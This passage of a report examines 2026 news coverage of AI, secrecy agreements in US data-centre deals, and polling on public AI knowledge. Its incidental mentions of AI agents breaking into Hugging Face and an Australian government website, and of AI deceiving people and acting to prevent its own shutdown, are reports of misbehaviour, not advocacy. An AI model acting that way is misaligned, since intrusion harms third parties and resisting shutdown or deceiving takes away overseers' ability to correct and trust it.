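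OpenAI funds journalism as well. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes the company's support for the American Journalism Project, which funds local newsrooms, and for a fellowship programme that provides engineering help and AI credits to newspapers such as The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Seattle Times. OpenAI also paid for Axios to expand its local news service into cities including Pittsburgh and Kansas City. This money may keep reporters employed, but much of the help is for using AI in the newsroom rather than investigating the companies that make it.

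A company can influence what people hear more directly by owning the outlet. OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for more than $100 million in spring 2026. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* finds that the show's analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say they want from regulation, and describes this as unsurprising given who owns the show. The hosts may have held the same views before the sale, so comparing episodes from before and after it would provide better evidence.

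### Reporters who know the subject

Almost any reporter can understand a press release about a new voice feature, but understanding a table of test scores for an internal model requires knowing what the tests measure and what earlier models scored. When Brennen presented the 2018 findings, he pointed out that news organisations had been cutting specialist reporters, including those who covered science and technology.

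Some outlets have since added specialists. By October 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR had an AI team, and *For reporters covering AI* (Sánchez, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes its work as an increasingly important and fast-moving beat. On *Scaling Laws* (Drew, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Drew of The Information and Jared Perlo of NBC News, who had both covered AI for years, discussed the barriers that reporters face in covering frontier AI. There is no good public count of full-time AI reporters, so it's hard to tell whether their number has kept up with the subject.

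Training matters for other journalists too, because AI now appears in stories about medicine, physics and schools. *AI is Changing Science* (Cutts, 2026) advises science reporters to learn the basic strengths and weaknesses of the different technologies called AI, and to ask whether a study's use of AI is noteworthy. Cutts adds that reporters who know their field well already have some protection against hype.

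Charities pay for some AI reporting directly. The Pulitzer Center funds investigations through its AI Accountability Network, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms and helps fund them. Some of Tarbell's money comes from donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. These grants could make coverage harsher, just as OpenAI's money could soften it, but nobody has measured either effect.

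Expertise can partly make up for a lack of access. A specialist could have reported some of Anthropic's acceleration from a system card published before METR's assessment, though an editor might still have asked why the story needed to run that day.

### What laboratories no longer publish

Reporters also have less technical material to work from than they did a few years ago. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion adjustable numbers, and described the mix of text used to train it. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish important work and could hold back some papers for six months.

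The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions and in the companies covered, but training data and training compute were among the areas where companies disclosed least. The laboratories have said less about how they made their models even as their system cards have become long and detailed, with more about what the models do in tests.

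When a company doesn't publish its methods, reporters depend more on company sources. An independent academic can read a published method and explain what is new about it, or why it might not work. Without the method, the academic can only comment on the company's description, so a reporter has less reason to call.

Technical papers don't automatically become news. In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report that described how it built its V3 model and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Most of the general press paid attention a month later, when DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's US download chart and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. The chatbot's popularity and the fall in share prices gave reporters an event to cover, and many reports then wrongly treated the $5.6 million as the full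 cost of developing the model.

### Why abstract results made headlines in 2026

In autumn 2026 several results from unreleased models made international news, although few readers could follow them and nobody outside the laboratories could try the models. One was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came with no product or striking photograph and didn't affect most people's lives. Reporters could still explain why the proof mattered without explaining how it worked, because mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859 and there was a million-dollar prize for doing so.

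The proof was also clearly correct, because a computer had checked it. Ordinary AI research is rarely so easy to judge. A typical result is a few extra points on a test that most readers have never heard of, and experts may disagree about whether the test measures anything useful.

The lattice cryptography results, which an internal Claude model also produced, drew attention more because they suggested a possible threat to encryption than because the problem was famous or the outcome simple. Encryption protects bank accounts and private messages, so people wanted to know whether theirs were safe. Even the news that cryptographers saw no threat was worth a headline, because people were already worried.

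Actual harm attracts still more attention. Columbia Journalism Review describes OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as the first wake-up call about AI's dangers for many Americans. Until the summer of 2026, debates about self-improving AI and swarms of agents had mostly stayed on podcasts by and for industry insiders. After the break-in, other journalists had a victim and a culprit to report on, and politicians from both parties soon called for investigations. This is less surprising given that bad news was more than three times as common as good news in Harcup and O'Neill's sample. An internal model that causes damage may well be a stronger story than a routine chatbot update.

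A famous problem, a clear verdict and a threat all seem to help, but none is essential. AP covered METR's assessment of Anthropic even though it had no famous problem or immediate victim, and its main figure had a wide margin of error. Like the other stories, the assessment had a publication date and a finding that fitted into one sentence.

These examples all made the news, so they can't show how often research with the same qualities goes unreported. A fair test would take every result the leading laboratories published in a given period, record which ones involved a famous problem, a clear verdict or a threat, and check which ones major outlets covered. It would still miss unpublished results.

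The coverage also told readers more about the results than about the systems behind them. For instance, the journalists who first reported the Riemann proof did not make clear that the model was unreleased.

Galtung and Ruge expected a subject to stay in the news more easily once it had made headlines, which should help the next result from an internal model get coverage. But they also expected surprising events to get the most coverage, and a fifth or sixth famous theorem may not surprise anyone.

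## How the building of data centres is reported, and what is kept from residents

Data-centre construction now gets considerable attention in the United States as a whole. Most Americans had heard of data centres by January 2026, local coverage grew quickly during the year, and dozens of communities voted on them in November. But many individual projects still get little attention in their early stages. Officials may negotiate with a developer for months, and even vote on parts of the deal, before residents or local reporters know that anyone plans to build.

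### From a survey in January to the ballot in November

Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 US adults between 20 and 26 January 2026. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% had heard or read a lot about data centres, 50% a little and 25% nothing at all. These figures measure awareness but not knowledge. The questionnaire, *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (Pew Research Center, 2026), told respondents that data centres power streaming services, AI and online banking, so Pew could not tell how many people already knew of the connection with AI.

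People who had heard more about data centres were more negative about them. Of those who had heard a lot, 67% said data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. For the environment, the figures were 63% and 48%. The survey can't show whether coverage turned some readers against data centres, because people who live near a planned site, or already dislike the idea, have more reason to follow the news. Those who had heard a lot were also less likely to answer "not sure", so part of the difference may come from their being more likely to have an opinion at all.

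Coverage kept growing after the survey. Be There Before's *Data Centers Special Report* (2026), a trends report for public-relations staff, says local coverage rose 186% in a year. It doesn't explain how it counted, so the exact figure deserves little weight. It also mentions national reporters who said their readers were losing interest in "the deluge of data center stories".

Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first local referendum against data centres in April 2026, and voters chose by about two to one to restrict future projects, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured limits in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition, including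 five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed development.

The score of 40 to 1 needs some qualification. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, and four came from the single town of Wilmington, Ohio. The places that voted were presumably ones where a project, or the fear of one, had already caused a dispute. But polls of wider populations had similar results. A Gallup poll in early March found that seven in ten people opposed building AI data centres in their area, with 48% strongly opposed. The Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* doesn't say whether the 48% is a share of everyone or of opponents, though the first is much more likely. In Ohio, which had 21 of the November measures, an October poll found that 71% favoured a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell,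 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. By then, Applied Digital had been building a data centre near the town for at least eight months. A vote can stop a planned project more easily than one already under construction, so it matters when residents first hear of a plan.

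### How Beaver Dam got its data centre

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is building a $1 billion data centre on 520 acres in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people. The nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch reconstructed how the project was kept secret. State and local officials had chosen the site for a major development of some kind as early as 2019. The secrecy began in 2023, when the city's development corporation signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a party to reveal specified information.

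| Date | Event | Months after the NDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | The development corporation signs an NDA with Balloonist LLC | 0 |
| July 2024 | The city council votes 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with Degas LLC | 7 |
| November 2024 | The council creates a special tax district to help fund the project | 11 |
| February 2025 | The corporation announces a "potential data center project" but doesn't name the company | 14 |
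| April 2025 | A news report identifies Meta as the likely company | 16 |
| December 2025 | Meta confirms its involvement | 24 |

The NDA covered even "the existence of the project", so the corporation could not have told a reporter whether a data centre was coming. Two shell companies, Balloonist and Degas, kept Meta's name out of the council's papers.

The council voted in public, but the agendas and minutes for July and November don't mention a data centre, so a resident deciding whether to attend would have had no reason to think the meetings were important. The tax district agreement does mention one. If anything had prompted a reporter to request it in November 2024, the reporter could have broken the story three months before the announcement.

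Trent Campbell, who leads the development corporation, says that it signed the NDA almost at the introductory stage, that nobody knew for months whether the project would happen, and that the city was as open as it could be. This is a fair defence of the first few months, but a much weaker one for November 2024, because by then the council was setting up public funding. When Meta eventually wrote on Facebook that it was honoured to have joined the community, "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this" was the first reply, posted by a resident.

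Residents elsewhere have used that opportunity. Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed an NDA with the same Balloonist LLC in February 2024. Two months later its council redefined "warehousing" in a land-use ordinance to include data centres, which helped clear the way for one. The city announced the $1.6 billion proposal in July 2025. By September the mayor had put it on hold, and in January 2026 the council reversed the change to the ordinance. The case suggests why a developer might prefer residents to find out late, though one case can't prove that earlier disclosure would have stopped the project in Beaver Dam.

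Residents of Boyce, Louisiana, got a public hearing on a data centre too late to affect the decision. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, a report by the Gulf States Newsroom, describes how a state-created board approved the $3.6 billion Applied Digital project on 23 April 2026, at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced the project in May, and residents got a town hall in June. Every board member had signed an NDA, as had at least five state senators. Officials said an environmental study had found negligible effects, but admitted they would not release it.

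### How common the agreements are

The most widely quoted figure comes from Virginia, where the sociologist Eric Bonds and the student Viktor Newby found NDAs in 25 of 31 cases. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* describes the cases as localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre, while Wisconsin Watch and Michigan Public call them projects. AI Now's description is more precise and probably correct. If so, about 80% of those localities had signed at least one NDA, but the share of projects covered by one could be lower, because a locality with several data centres may have signed an NDA for only one of them.

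Wisconsin Watch found non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) in four of the seven major data centre projects then pending in the state: Beaver Dam, Menomonie, Kenosha and Janesville. Secrecy varied among them. Janesville announced in July 2025 that developers had approached it, two months before it signed its NDA, so the agreement could not have hidden the idea of a data centre. In Kenosha, news of the proposal came out about six months after the signing.

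A project can also stay hidden without an NDA. Staff in DeForest, Wisconsin, were discussing strategy with the developer QTS in March 2025, seven months before the village announced the project. In November the village president told residents that board members had learned of it only "in the last couple of weeks", although QTS had offered them individual meetings about ten weeks earlier. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) lists DeForest among the places with NDAs, apparently by mistake, because the investigation it cites found none there.

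In Pennsylvania, the newsroom Spotlight PA used public records requests to find at least eight NDAs that township, county and state officials had signed. Huangpu reports in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* that most did not specify which information was confidential. The count excludes officials who refused to sign. Craig High, a supervisor in Anthony Township, turned down an NDA that Talen Energy required for a meeting, and learned only months later that the company wanted to build a data centre.

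These investigations all began in places where somebody already suspected secrecy, and nobody has counted NDAs across a representative sample of American projects. The investigations still show that NDAs are ordinary practice in the industry, and industry representatives readily confirm this.

### Why developers want secrecy

Developers mainly cite competition as the reason for secrecy. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Spotlight PA that rivals who learn about a site can work out a company's plans, and that the news can raise land prices. He pointed out that restaurants and large retailers use non-disclosure agreements too. Tricia Braun, who runs a similar coalition in Wisconsin, thinks the public should hear about a proposal once staff have checked the zoning, power and water and elected officials are ready to consider approving it.

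Both concerns are real but temporary. A rise in land prices can't hurt a developer that has already bought the land or secured an option on it. Even Braun's standard would have required Beaver Dam to speak up before the vote in July 2024, seven months earlier than it did.

Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, says securities law is the company's main reason for using NDAs. The company's shares trade publicly, and news of a new campus could move the price, so an NDA protects officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. This explains why a company would want officials to stay quiet before an announcement, but not why the announcement should come after the official decisions, since the legal problem goes away once the news is public.

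Cummins concedes that the NDAs feel "sneaky to people" and says the company generally lets local officials decide how to inform the public, but the director of the board in Boyce says Applied Digital required the NDAs.

Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argues that NDAs make government more forthcoming, because companies will share more and let more officials into the talks. Officials may learn more this way, but critics say the arrangement makes them accountable to the company instead of to voters. David Cuillier, who studies freedom of information at the University of Florida, says secrecy also helps developers seek the best deal from county to county, because each county negotiates without knowing what the others have offered.

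West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data centre without any NDA. Its officials put the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the final contract on the parish website. Residents still worry about noise, water and tax breaks, but they can read what their government promised. The project is a counterexample to the claim that projects "just don't happen" without NDAs, though one case doesn't prove that every developer would accept such terms. Microsoft, which had an NDA with Kenosha, has since pledged to stop using them with local governments.

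### Attempts to ban the agreements

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills against data-centre non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), but by 21 August 2026 only Delaware's had passed a legislature (Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026)). Delaware's bill passed in June and went to the governor. It covers state agencies, counties and municipalities, but only for data centres that can use at least 100 megawatts (Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026)). In July, similar bills were still under consideration in Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania and had stalled in nine states (North Dakota Legislature's *Other States’ Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026)). One of the nine was Wisconsin, where a Senate committee had approved the bill by four votes to one in March (WisPolitics' *Data center nda ban clears senate committee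 with bipartisan support* (2026)).

State efforts to ban non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) in data centre projects had mixed results in autumn 2026. On 1 September, North Dakota's governor, Kelly Armstrong, joined business groups in opposing a state ban (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*), and the state Senate rejected it within days (Erickson, 2026, *Bill banning data center & industrial project NDAs falls*). New Jersey's Senate revived the idea and passed a ban in October (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals*). In Pennsylvania, the governor has banned NDAs for agencies under his control. The state House voted 171–31 to deny a tax exemption to data centres that use them, and around the start of October a Senate committee approved a bill to ban them outright (*Pa. Senate committee advances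 bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*).

The timing of disclosure may matter more than whether an NDA exists. Supervisors in Pima County, Arizona, adopted a rule that ends every NDA 90 days before a public body votes and then requires officials to release all the details. Under that rule, the Beaver Dam project would have become public by about April 2024, ten months before it was actually announced. A much weaker Florida law allows 12 months of secrecy before officials must disclose a development agreement. If those 12 months had started with Beaver Dam's NDA, they would have ended in December 2024, after both council votes.

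Oklahoma requires very large electricity customers to notify county commissioners and neighbours within 60 days of buying land. The requirement applies whether or not a local government has signed an NDA, so it would help in a place like DeForest, which never signed one. But the notice comes after the purchase, when the developer has already committed money to the site.

### Building where local news is weak

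Data centre deals are easier to keep from residents when few reporters are looking for them. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Data Centers in the Land of Diminished Local News* (2026) describes how El Paso, Texas, agreed in 2023 to a Meta data centre with 35 years of tax breaks. Meta was using a company called Wurldwide LLC, and local reporters missed the deal. Diego Mendoza-Moyers, who covers energy for El Paso Matters, says that if he doesn't tell a story, sometimes nobody else will. He now thinks he should have read the council's and water utility's agendas more closely.

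In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, BorderPlex Digital Assets announced a development that became Project Jupiter, a $165 billion plan backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The first announcement didn't name OpenAI or Oracle, so the local newspaper's first article didn't either. Heath Haussamen, an independent journalist there, says it is a fact that some big companies "look for communities that are news deserts".

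CJR offers only Haussamen's word that developers favour places with weak local news. It cites no company document that lists weak local news as an advantage, and it doesn't compare the places developers chose with those they rejected. Developers may simply be choosing places with the land and power a very large data centre needs, and places with cheap land tend to have few people and therefore few reporters. El Paso had a daily newspaper, a nonprofit newsroom, a business weekly and several broadcasters, and they still missed the story. Virginia has one of the country's largest concentrations of data centres, many of them within easy reach of Washington's newspapers.

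Developers' shortlists of sites would allow a proper test of Haussamen's suspicion. It would become much stronger if companies repeatedly chose the site with fewer reporters over others with similar land, power and taxes, and stronger still if a company memo mentioned press scrutiny. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that developers build in some places where local news is weak, and that weak news then makes their secrecy more effective. The shell companies show that developers wanted to hide their identity, but not that they chose a county for its lack of journalists.

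There is better evidence that somebody tried to influence opinion in New Mexico after Project Jupiter became public. Joshua Bowling, of the news site SourceNM, found advertisements for the project in mailboxes and on the front pages of three newspapers. A group called Elevate New Mexico ran them, and a public-affairs firm with a data-centre advisory business paid for some. Bowling could not establish who was behind the group. Haussamen's articles spread so widely on social media that strangers recognised his name at the grocery store. One persistent reporter can do a lot to inform residents, but only once there is a document or a rumour to start from.

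### Bills, water and noise

According to CJR, most data-centre stories now have an environmental frame, and the local reporters it interviewed were uneasy about this. Mendoza-Moyers calculated that Meta's El Paso site would use about 400,000 gallons of water a day, less than half a percent of the 110 million the system supplies. Even the contract's maximum of 750,000 gallons would be about 0.7%. He also traced a recent rise in electricity rates to decisions the utility made four or five years earlier, though residents had linked it to the data centre. He thinks the larger story is about corporate power, with expensive lawyers outnegotiating local officials.

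However, it is reasonable to cover data centres as an environmental issue. The head of the same water utility told Mendoza-Moyers that he didn't think the city could supply water to another such site. In New Mexico, Bowling calculated from air-quality permits that Project Jupiter would emit more greenhouse gases than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined.

Stories about the November votes focused on similar subjects. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, presents the results as a sign of anger over utility costs and pollution. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and strain on the grid. Bonatesta's summary gives one measure's limits in acres, megawatts and gallons, with no mention of AI.

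Even excellent reporting on secrecy can leave out what the computers are for. Wisconsin Watch's long investigation has one sentence explaining the role of data centres in AI, and Huangpu's article on Pennsylvania has none. A few articles can't represent all the coverage, and nobody seems to have counted how many stories explain what the computing is for. Still, a resident could read all of these articles carefully and not learn that laboratories use such buildings to develop models the public has never seen.

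*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed 473 bills from the 2026 state legislatures on behalf of an environmental justice group. Opposition to AI itself motivates some local activists, but Bernard found it "almost entirely absent" from the state bills. In Congress, by contrast, at least 13 of the 43 data-centre bills named AI in their titles.

News coverage tells the public a great deal about how data centres affect nearby residents and very little about their role in building frontier AI, and there are good reasons for this. Neighbours hear the same generators whether the chips are training a model or streaming films, and a town council has authority over land and noise but not over AI research. Reporters may also find nobody who can tell them what a data centre will be used for. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, the lawyer for a planned data centre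 said that several companies were interested and the developer would choose one after getting approval. If so, the developer did not yet know what the computing would be for.

### What outsiders can work out

Public documents reveal a lot about a site. In Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, a commissioner who had signed an NDA didn't disclose Amazon's name, but it became public when the county recorded the deed. A deed identifies the company only if it buys the land in its own name. Contracts and permits are also often more reliable than publicity. Oracle says Project Jupiter will create more than 1,500 permanent jobs "onsite or in the community", but Haussamen reported that the companies' own hiring plan is for 750 full-time and 50 part-time employees.

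A data centre's power draw gives a rough estimate of its computing capacity. Applied Digital's site in Boyce will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025 imply about 1.1 kilowatts per Nvidia H100 chip or equivalent. At that rate, Boyce could run the equivalent of roughly 275,000 H100s, or about 16% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the time. The true number could be considerably higher, because newer chips do more work per watt.

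Permits and contracts usually set a maximum, so they can also mislead. El Paso's water contract allows nearly twice as much water as the utility expects Meta to use. A company may build in stages, leave capacity idle while it waits for chips, or never finish.

Satellite images show which data centre buildings have roofs and whether the substation and cooling equipment are in place. Epoch AI combines such images with permits and company statements to track large AI data centres. Cooling equipment is a particularly useful clue to a site's power use, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. But the images are of little use to residents who want to prevent a project, because the council has normally voted by the time bulldozers appear in them.

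Deeds, permits and photographs don't show whether a data centre's chips are training a model or serving customers. Steady power use might be a sign of a long training run, but a busy chatbot service could look similar, and the utility rarely publishes hourly figures for one customer.

New disclosure rules will make the physical details of data centres public first. *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven data-centre laws in September 2026, three of which require operators to report their use of water and other resources. Newsom had vetoed a water-reporting bill a year earlier because he feared it would hold back AI. Californians should be able to learn from the new reports how much water a data centre uses, but they would still have to ask the company what the centre is computing.

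## What the public knows about AI

Nearly all American adults have heard of AI, and about half use a chatbot. Pollsters can measure this fairly easily, but testing what people know is harder. Many of the test questions are about how chatbots work, so the answers give little idea of whether people know what the strongest models can do.

### What people have heard

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that 96% had "heard or read" at least a little about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports this as the share who know at least a little about AI, but the question measured awareness, not knowledge.

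| Pew survey | Heard or read a lot | A little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 3% |

The first of these surveys took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose seven points with each new survey until June 2025, then only one point in the next. Pew dropped a short definition of AI from the question in 2026, which may have affected the last figure.

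Chatbots are now almost as familiar as AI itself. In February 2026, 87% of adults had heard at least a little about them, up from 72% in August 2024, and 49% used one. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 44%, followed by Gemini at 24% and Microsoft's Copilot at 17%. Anthropic's Claude was used by 6%.

### The first thing that comes to mind

Pew also asked people to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind. The most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, including people who named a brand such as ChatGPT. Robots or science fiction were mentioned by 8%, images and videos by 7%, and generative AI or large language models, the kind of model behind most chatbots, by 6%. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents.

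An open question like this is a good way to find out what people think of first, because the pollster doesn't supply a list of answers. The question also seems to have come before any that mentioned chatbots. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, which interviews researchers about AI and other subjects, that most people don't think about AI all the time, so pollsters have to design their questions very carefully.

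The answers record only each person's first thought, so they can't show what else people know. An engineer who reads every system card might still write "ChatGPT". The wording also encouraged people to name products, since a data centre isn't a type of AI. None of Pew's published categories is for data centres, although three-quarters of Americans had told Pew a month earlier that they had heard of them. The answers also can't show whether people thought of chatbots because of the news or because they had recently used one.

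Pew asked the question before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website. If a later survey repeated the question and many more people named agents, that would suggest the incidents had changed how the public pictures AI.

Awareness in other countries is similarly concentrated on a few brands. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 90% of respondents across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US had heard of at least one of 13 AI tools, up from 78% a year earlier. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country in June and July 2025. On average, 73% had heard of ChatGPT, 50% of Gemini and 46% of Meta AI, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Claude was little known to much of the public in all six countries.

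These percentages may be somewhat high. YouGov drew its samples from people who had signed up for online panels, and the Reuters Institute warns that such people tend to be better educated and more politically active than average. The figure for Claude may have changed substantially since mid-2025, because Anthropic was in the news much more often in 2026.

### Tests of knowledge

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research tested 2,301 US adults on how chatbots work. The education researcher Mishra reanalysed the institute's published data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write text to answer questions. Only 39% knew that the models learn by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had given them rules for how to write.

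People did worse when the pollsters asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question:

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it has learned (correct) | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Random guessing among the four options would have produced 25% correct answers. Regular users did no better than everyone else, at 27%. Mishra worries about the database answer in particular, because people who think a chatbot is looking up verified facts may trust it too much. Only 51% knew that "hallucination" means that an AI makes things up. Non-users did slightly better than users, at 52% to 49%, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

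YouGov found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model". Vocabulary is a weaker test of what people know about AI, because they can understand a good deal about it without knowing the abbreviation.

Neither test covers what models can do, and someone can understand how a chatbot works without knowing that. For example, a person who correctly says that a chatbot guesses the next word might conclude that it could never prove a theorem.

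Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults when AI would have each of 16 abilities, with "already can" and "never" among the options. The results are in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which comes from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Of those surveyed, 24% scored high (at least 12 correct answers), 61% moderate (8 to 11) and 15% low. Many knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

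Tests like this go out of date quickly. Bryson Gillette marked people as correct if they said AI could not run a successful company, and the right answer to that question can change within a year or two. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes an earlier test by the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, in which 16% of 1,547 adults got at least 12 of 20 true-or-false questions right. Comparing the two pass rates would reveal very little about whether the public has learned anything, because the questions and the technology both changed.

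In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens how AI compares with people. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said it was better and 28% said it was worse. The comparison has no simple correct answer, because "people" might mean an average person or an expert, and reasoning includes much more than mathematics. Still, an AI model had reached gold-medal standard on mathematics olympiad problems a year earlier, so at least some of the 28% were probably underrating the best models.

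None of these pollsters reports how many people know that laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. A simple yes-or-no question would overstate the number, because some people would guess. Suppose that a share k of the public really knows, and that everyone else says yes with probability g. The share who say yes will then be:

p = k + (1 − k)g

If 70% of people say yes when a poll asks whether an event happened, and those who don't know guess at random (g = 0.5), only 40% know. But many people suspect companies of hiding things. If those who don't know say yes 70% of the time, the result could be the same even if nobody knew. A pollster could separate knowledge from suspicion by listing several real and invented events and asking which ones had happened. People who had followed the news would pick out Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale, while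 people who were only suspicious would choose the invented events about as often as the real ones.

### Judging AI by one's own chatbot

Using a chatbot is a reasonable way to learn about AI, but users can easily draw conclusions about the whole field from one product, usually a free one. In another poll, YouGov found that 81% of American AI users had free or basic versions, 12% had access through an employer and 8% paid for a premium subscription themselves. Even among the keenest users, only 16% had their own premium subscription. If about half of adults use AI, the 8% amounts to roughly 4% of all adults. This is fairly close to the 3% of US households that pay for AI for personal use, according to CPTV, a public broadcaster in Connecticut.

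Free versions often limit access to a company's strongest models or give them less time to work on an answer. People with a free account may therefore be judging something well below the best product on sale. That product may itself be weaker than the best unreleased model, a gap that even people with the most expensive subscription can't see.

Paying customers also use AI differently. In a spring 2026 survey of over 2,000 US adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, users whose employers paid for a subscription were far more likely to use AI for work than free users were, and people who paid for themselves fell in between. Someone who gives a model long tasks at work will see abilities that someone who asks it for recipes will not. But employers presumably buy subscriptions for staff whose work suits AI, so the survey doesn't show that a better model changed anyone's habits. It also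 doesn't show whether free users underrate AI.

People who judge an AI model by a single task can overestimate or underestimate it, because models are uneven. The same model might write excellent computer code and then make a silly mistake about a train timetable, so a programmer and a traveller could form opposite opinions of it. A fluent answer can also impress someone who doesn't know enough about the subject to notice that it is wrong.

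Mistakes are also easy to remember, and regular users will keep seeing them even as models improve. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong. Someone who asks 50 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the error rate falls to a quarter of that, 0.5%, someone who asks ten questions a day will still get a wrong answer about every three weeks, and so will still have a recent mistake to tell friends about.

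Evidence is mixed on whether using AI improves people's judgement of it. In YouGov's July poll, heavy users were more likely than people who rarely or never used AI to rate it above humans at facts, reasoning and creativity. They may have seen more of what it can do, but people who already admire AI are also more likely to use it. In Bryson Gillette's test, people with high, moderate and low scores used AI about equally often, except that low scorers were more likely never to have tried it.

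About half of American adults don't use AI chatbots, so they have no current experience of them. When Pew asked these non-users for their major reasons, 60% cited lack of interest and 45% cited doubts about accuracy. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT after a bad answer in 2023 could keep that impression of chatbots for years unless news coverage or a friend corrects it.

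### Whether coverage causes the beliefs

ChatGPT is the most prominent AI product in both news coverage and public awareness. CARMA counted far more coverage of DeepSeek than of Claude in 2025. The Reuters Institute found that 20% of the people it surveyed recognised DeepSeek, and attributed this to heavy coverage of its new model that January.

Other brands fit this pattern less well. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was often in the headlines, but outside the US it was less well known than DeepSeek. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, so many people have come across it without reading any news. Its recognition reached 63% in Argentina. A product's popularity may also explain both the coverage and the awareness, since reporters write about widely used products.

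McCombs and Shaw faced the same difficulty in Chapel Hill. They found a correlation of about 0.97 between coverage and voters' priorities, where 1 would be a perfect match, but it would be just as high if editors were following the public. Politicians can also influence both the coverage and the priorities. Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, notes that most scholars accept that media and politics depend on each other, but most research examines only one direction of influence.

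The best way to separate cause from effect is to choose at random when stories appear. King (2018) explains in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* that researchers could seldom do this because news outlets compete for readers and don't let academics decide what they publish. Researchers had instead looked for accidents that resembled an experiment, such as a new television tower whose signal didn't reach homes behind a hill.

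King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, managed to run a real experiment, in these steps:

1. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets. According to Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation*, they first contacted the outlets in 2011, and knew that their request conflicted with any reputable newsroom's code of ethics.

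2. They chose groups of outlets to write about the same broad policy area. The outlets wrote the articles, and the researchers approved the subjects.

3. They assigned the publication dates at random. Other events were then no more likely to fall in a week with the articles than in a week without them, except by chance.

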